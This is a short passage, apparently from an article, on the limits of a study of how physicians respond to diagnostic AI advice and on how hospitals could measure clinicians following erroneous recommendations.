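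*Do as AI say*, a study of how physicians respond to diagnostic advice, acknowledges that a web-based test can't fully capture the risk of a real decision. Participants don't risk being sued over their answers. In practice, worry about liability could lead a physician to accept a flag that she would have dismissed in an experiment, or to check the advice more carefully.

Researchers can't ethically plant dangerous errors in advice about real patients, but they can study the errors that software makes on its own. A hospital can look for patients whose later tests showed that a recommendation was wrong, and count how many clinicians had followed it. It would have to search the cases where clinicians followed the AI as well as the overrides, and it would miss any error that later tests didn't reveal.
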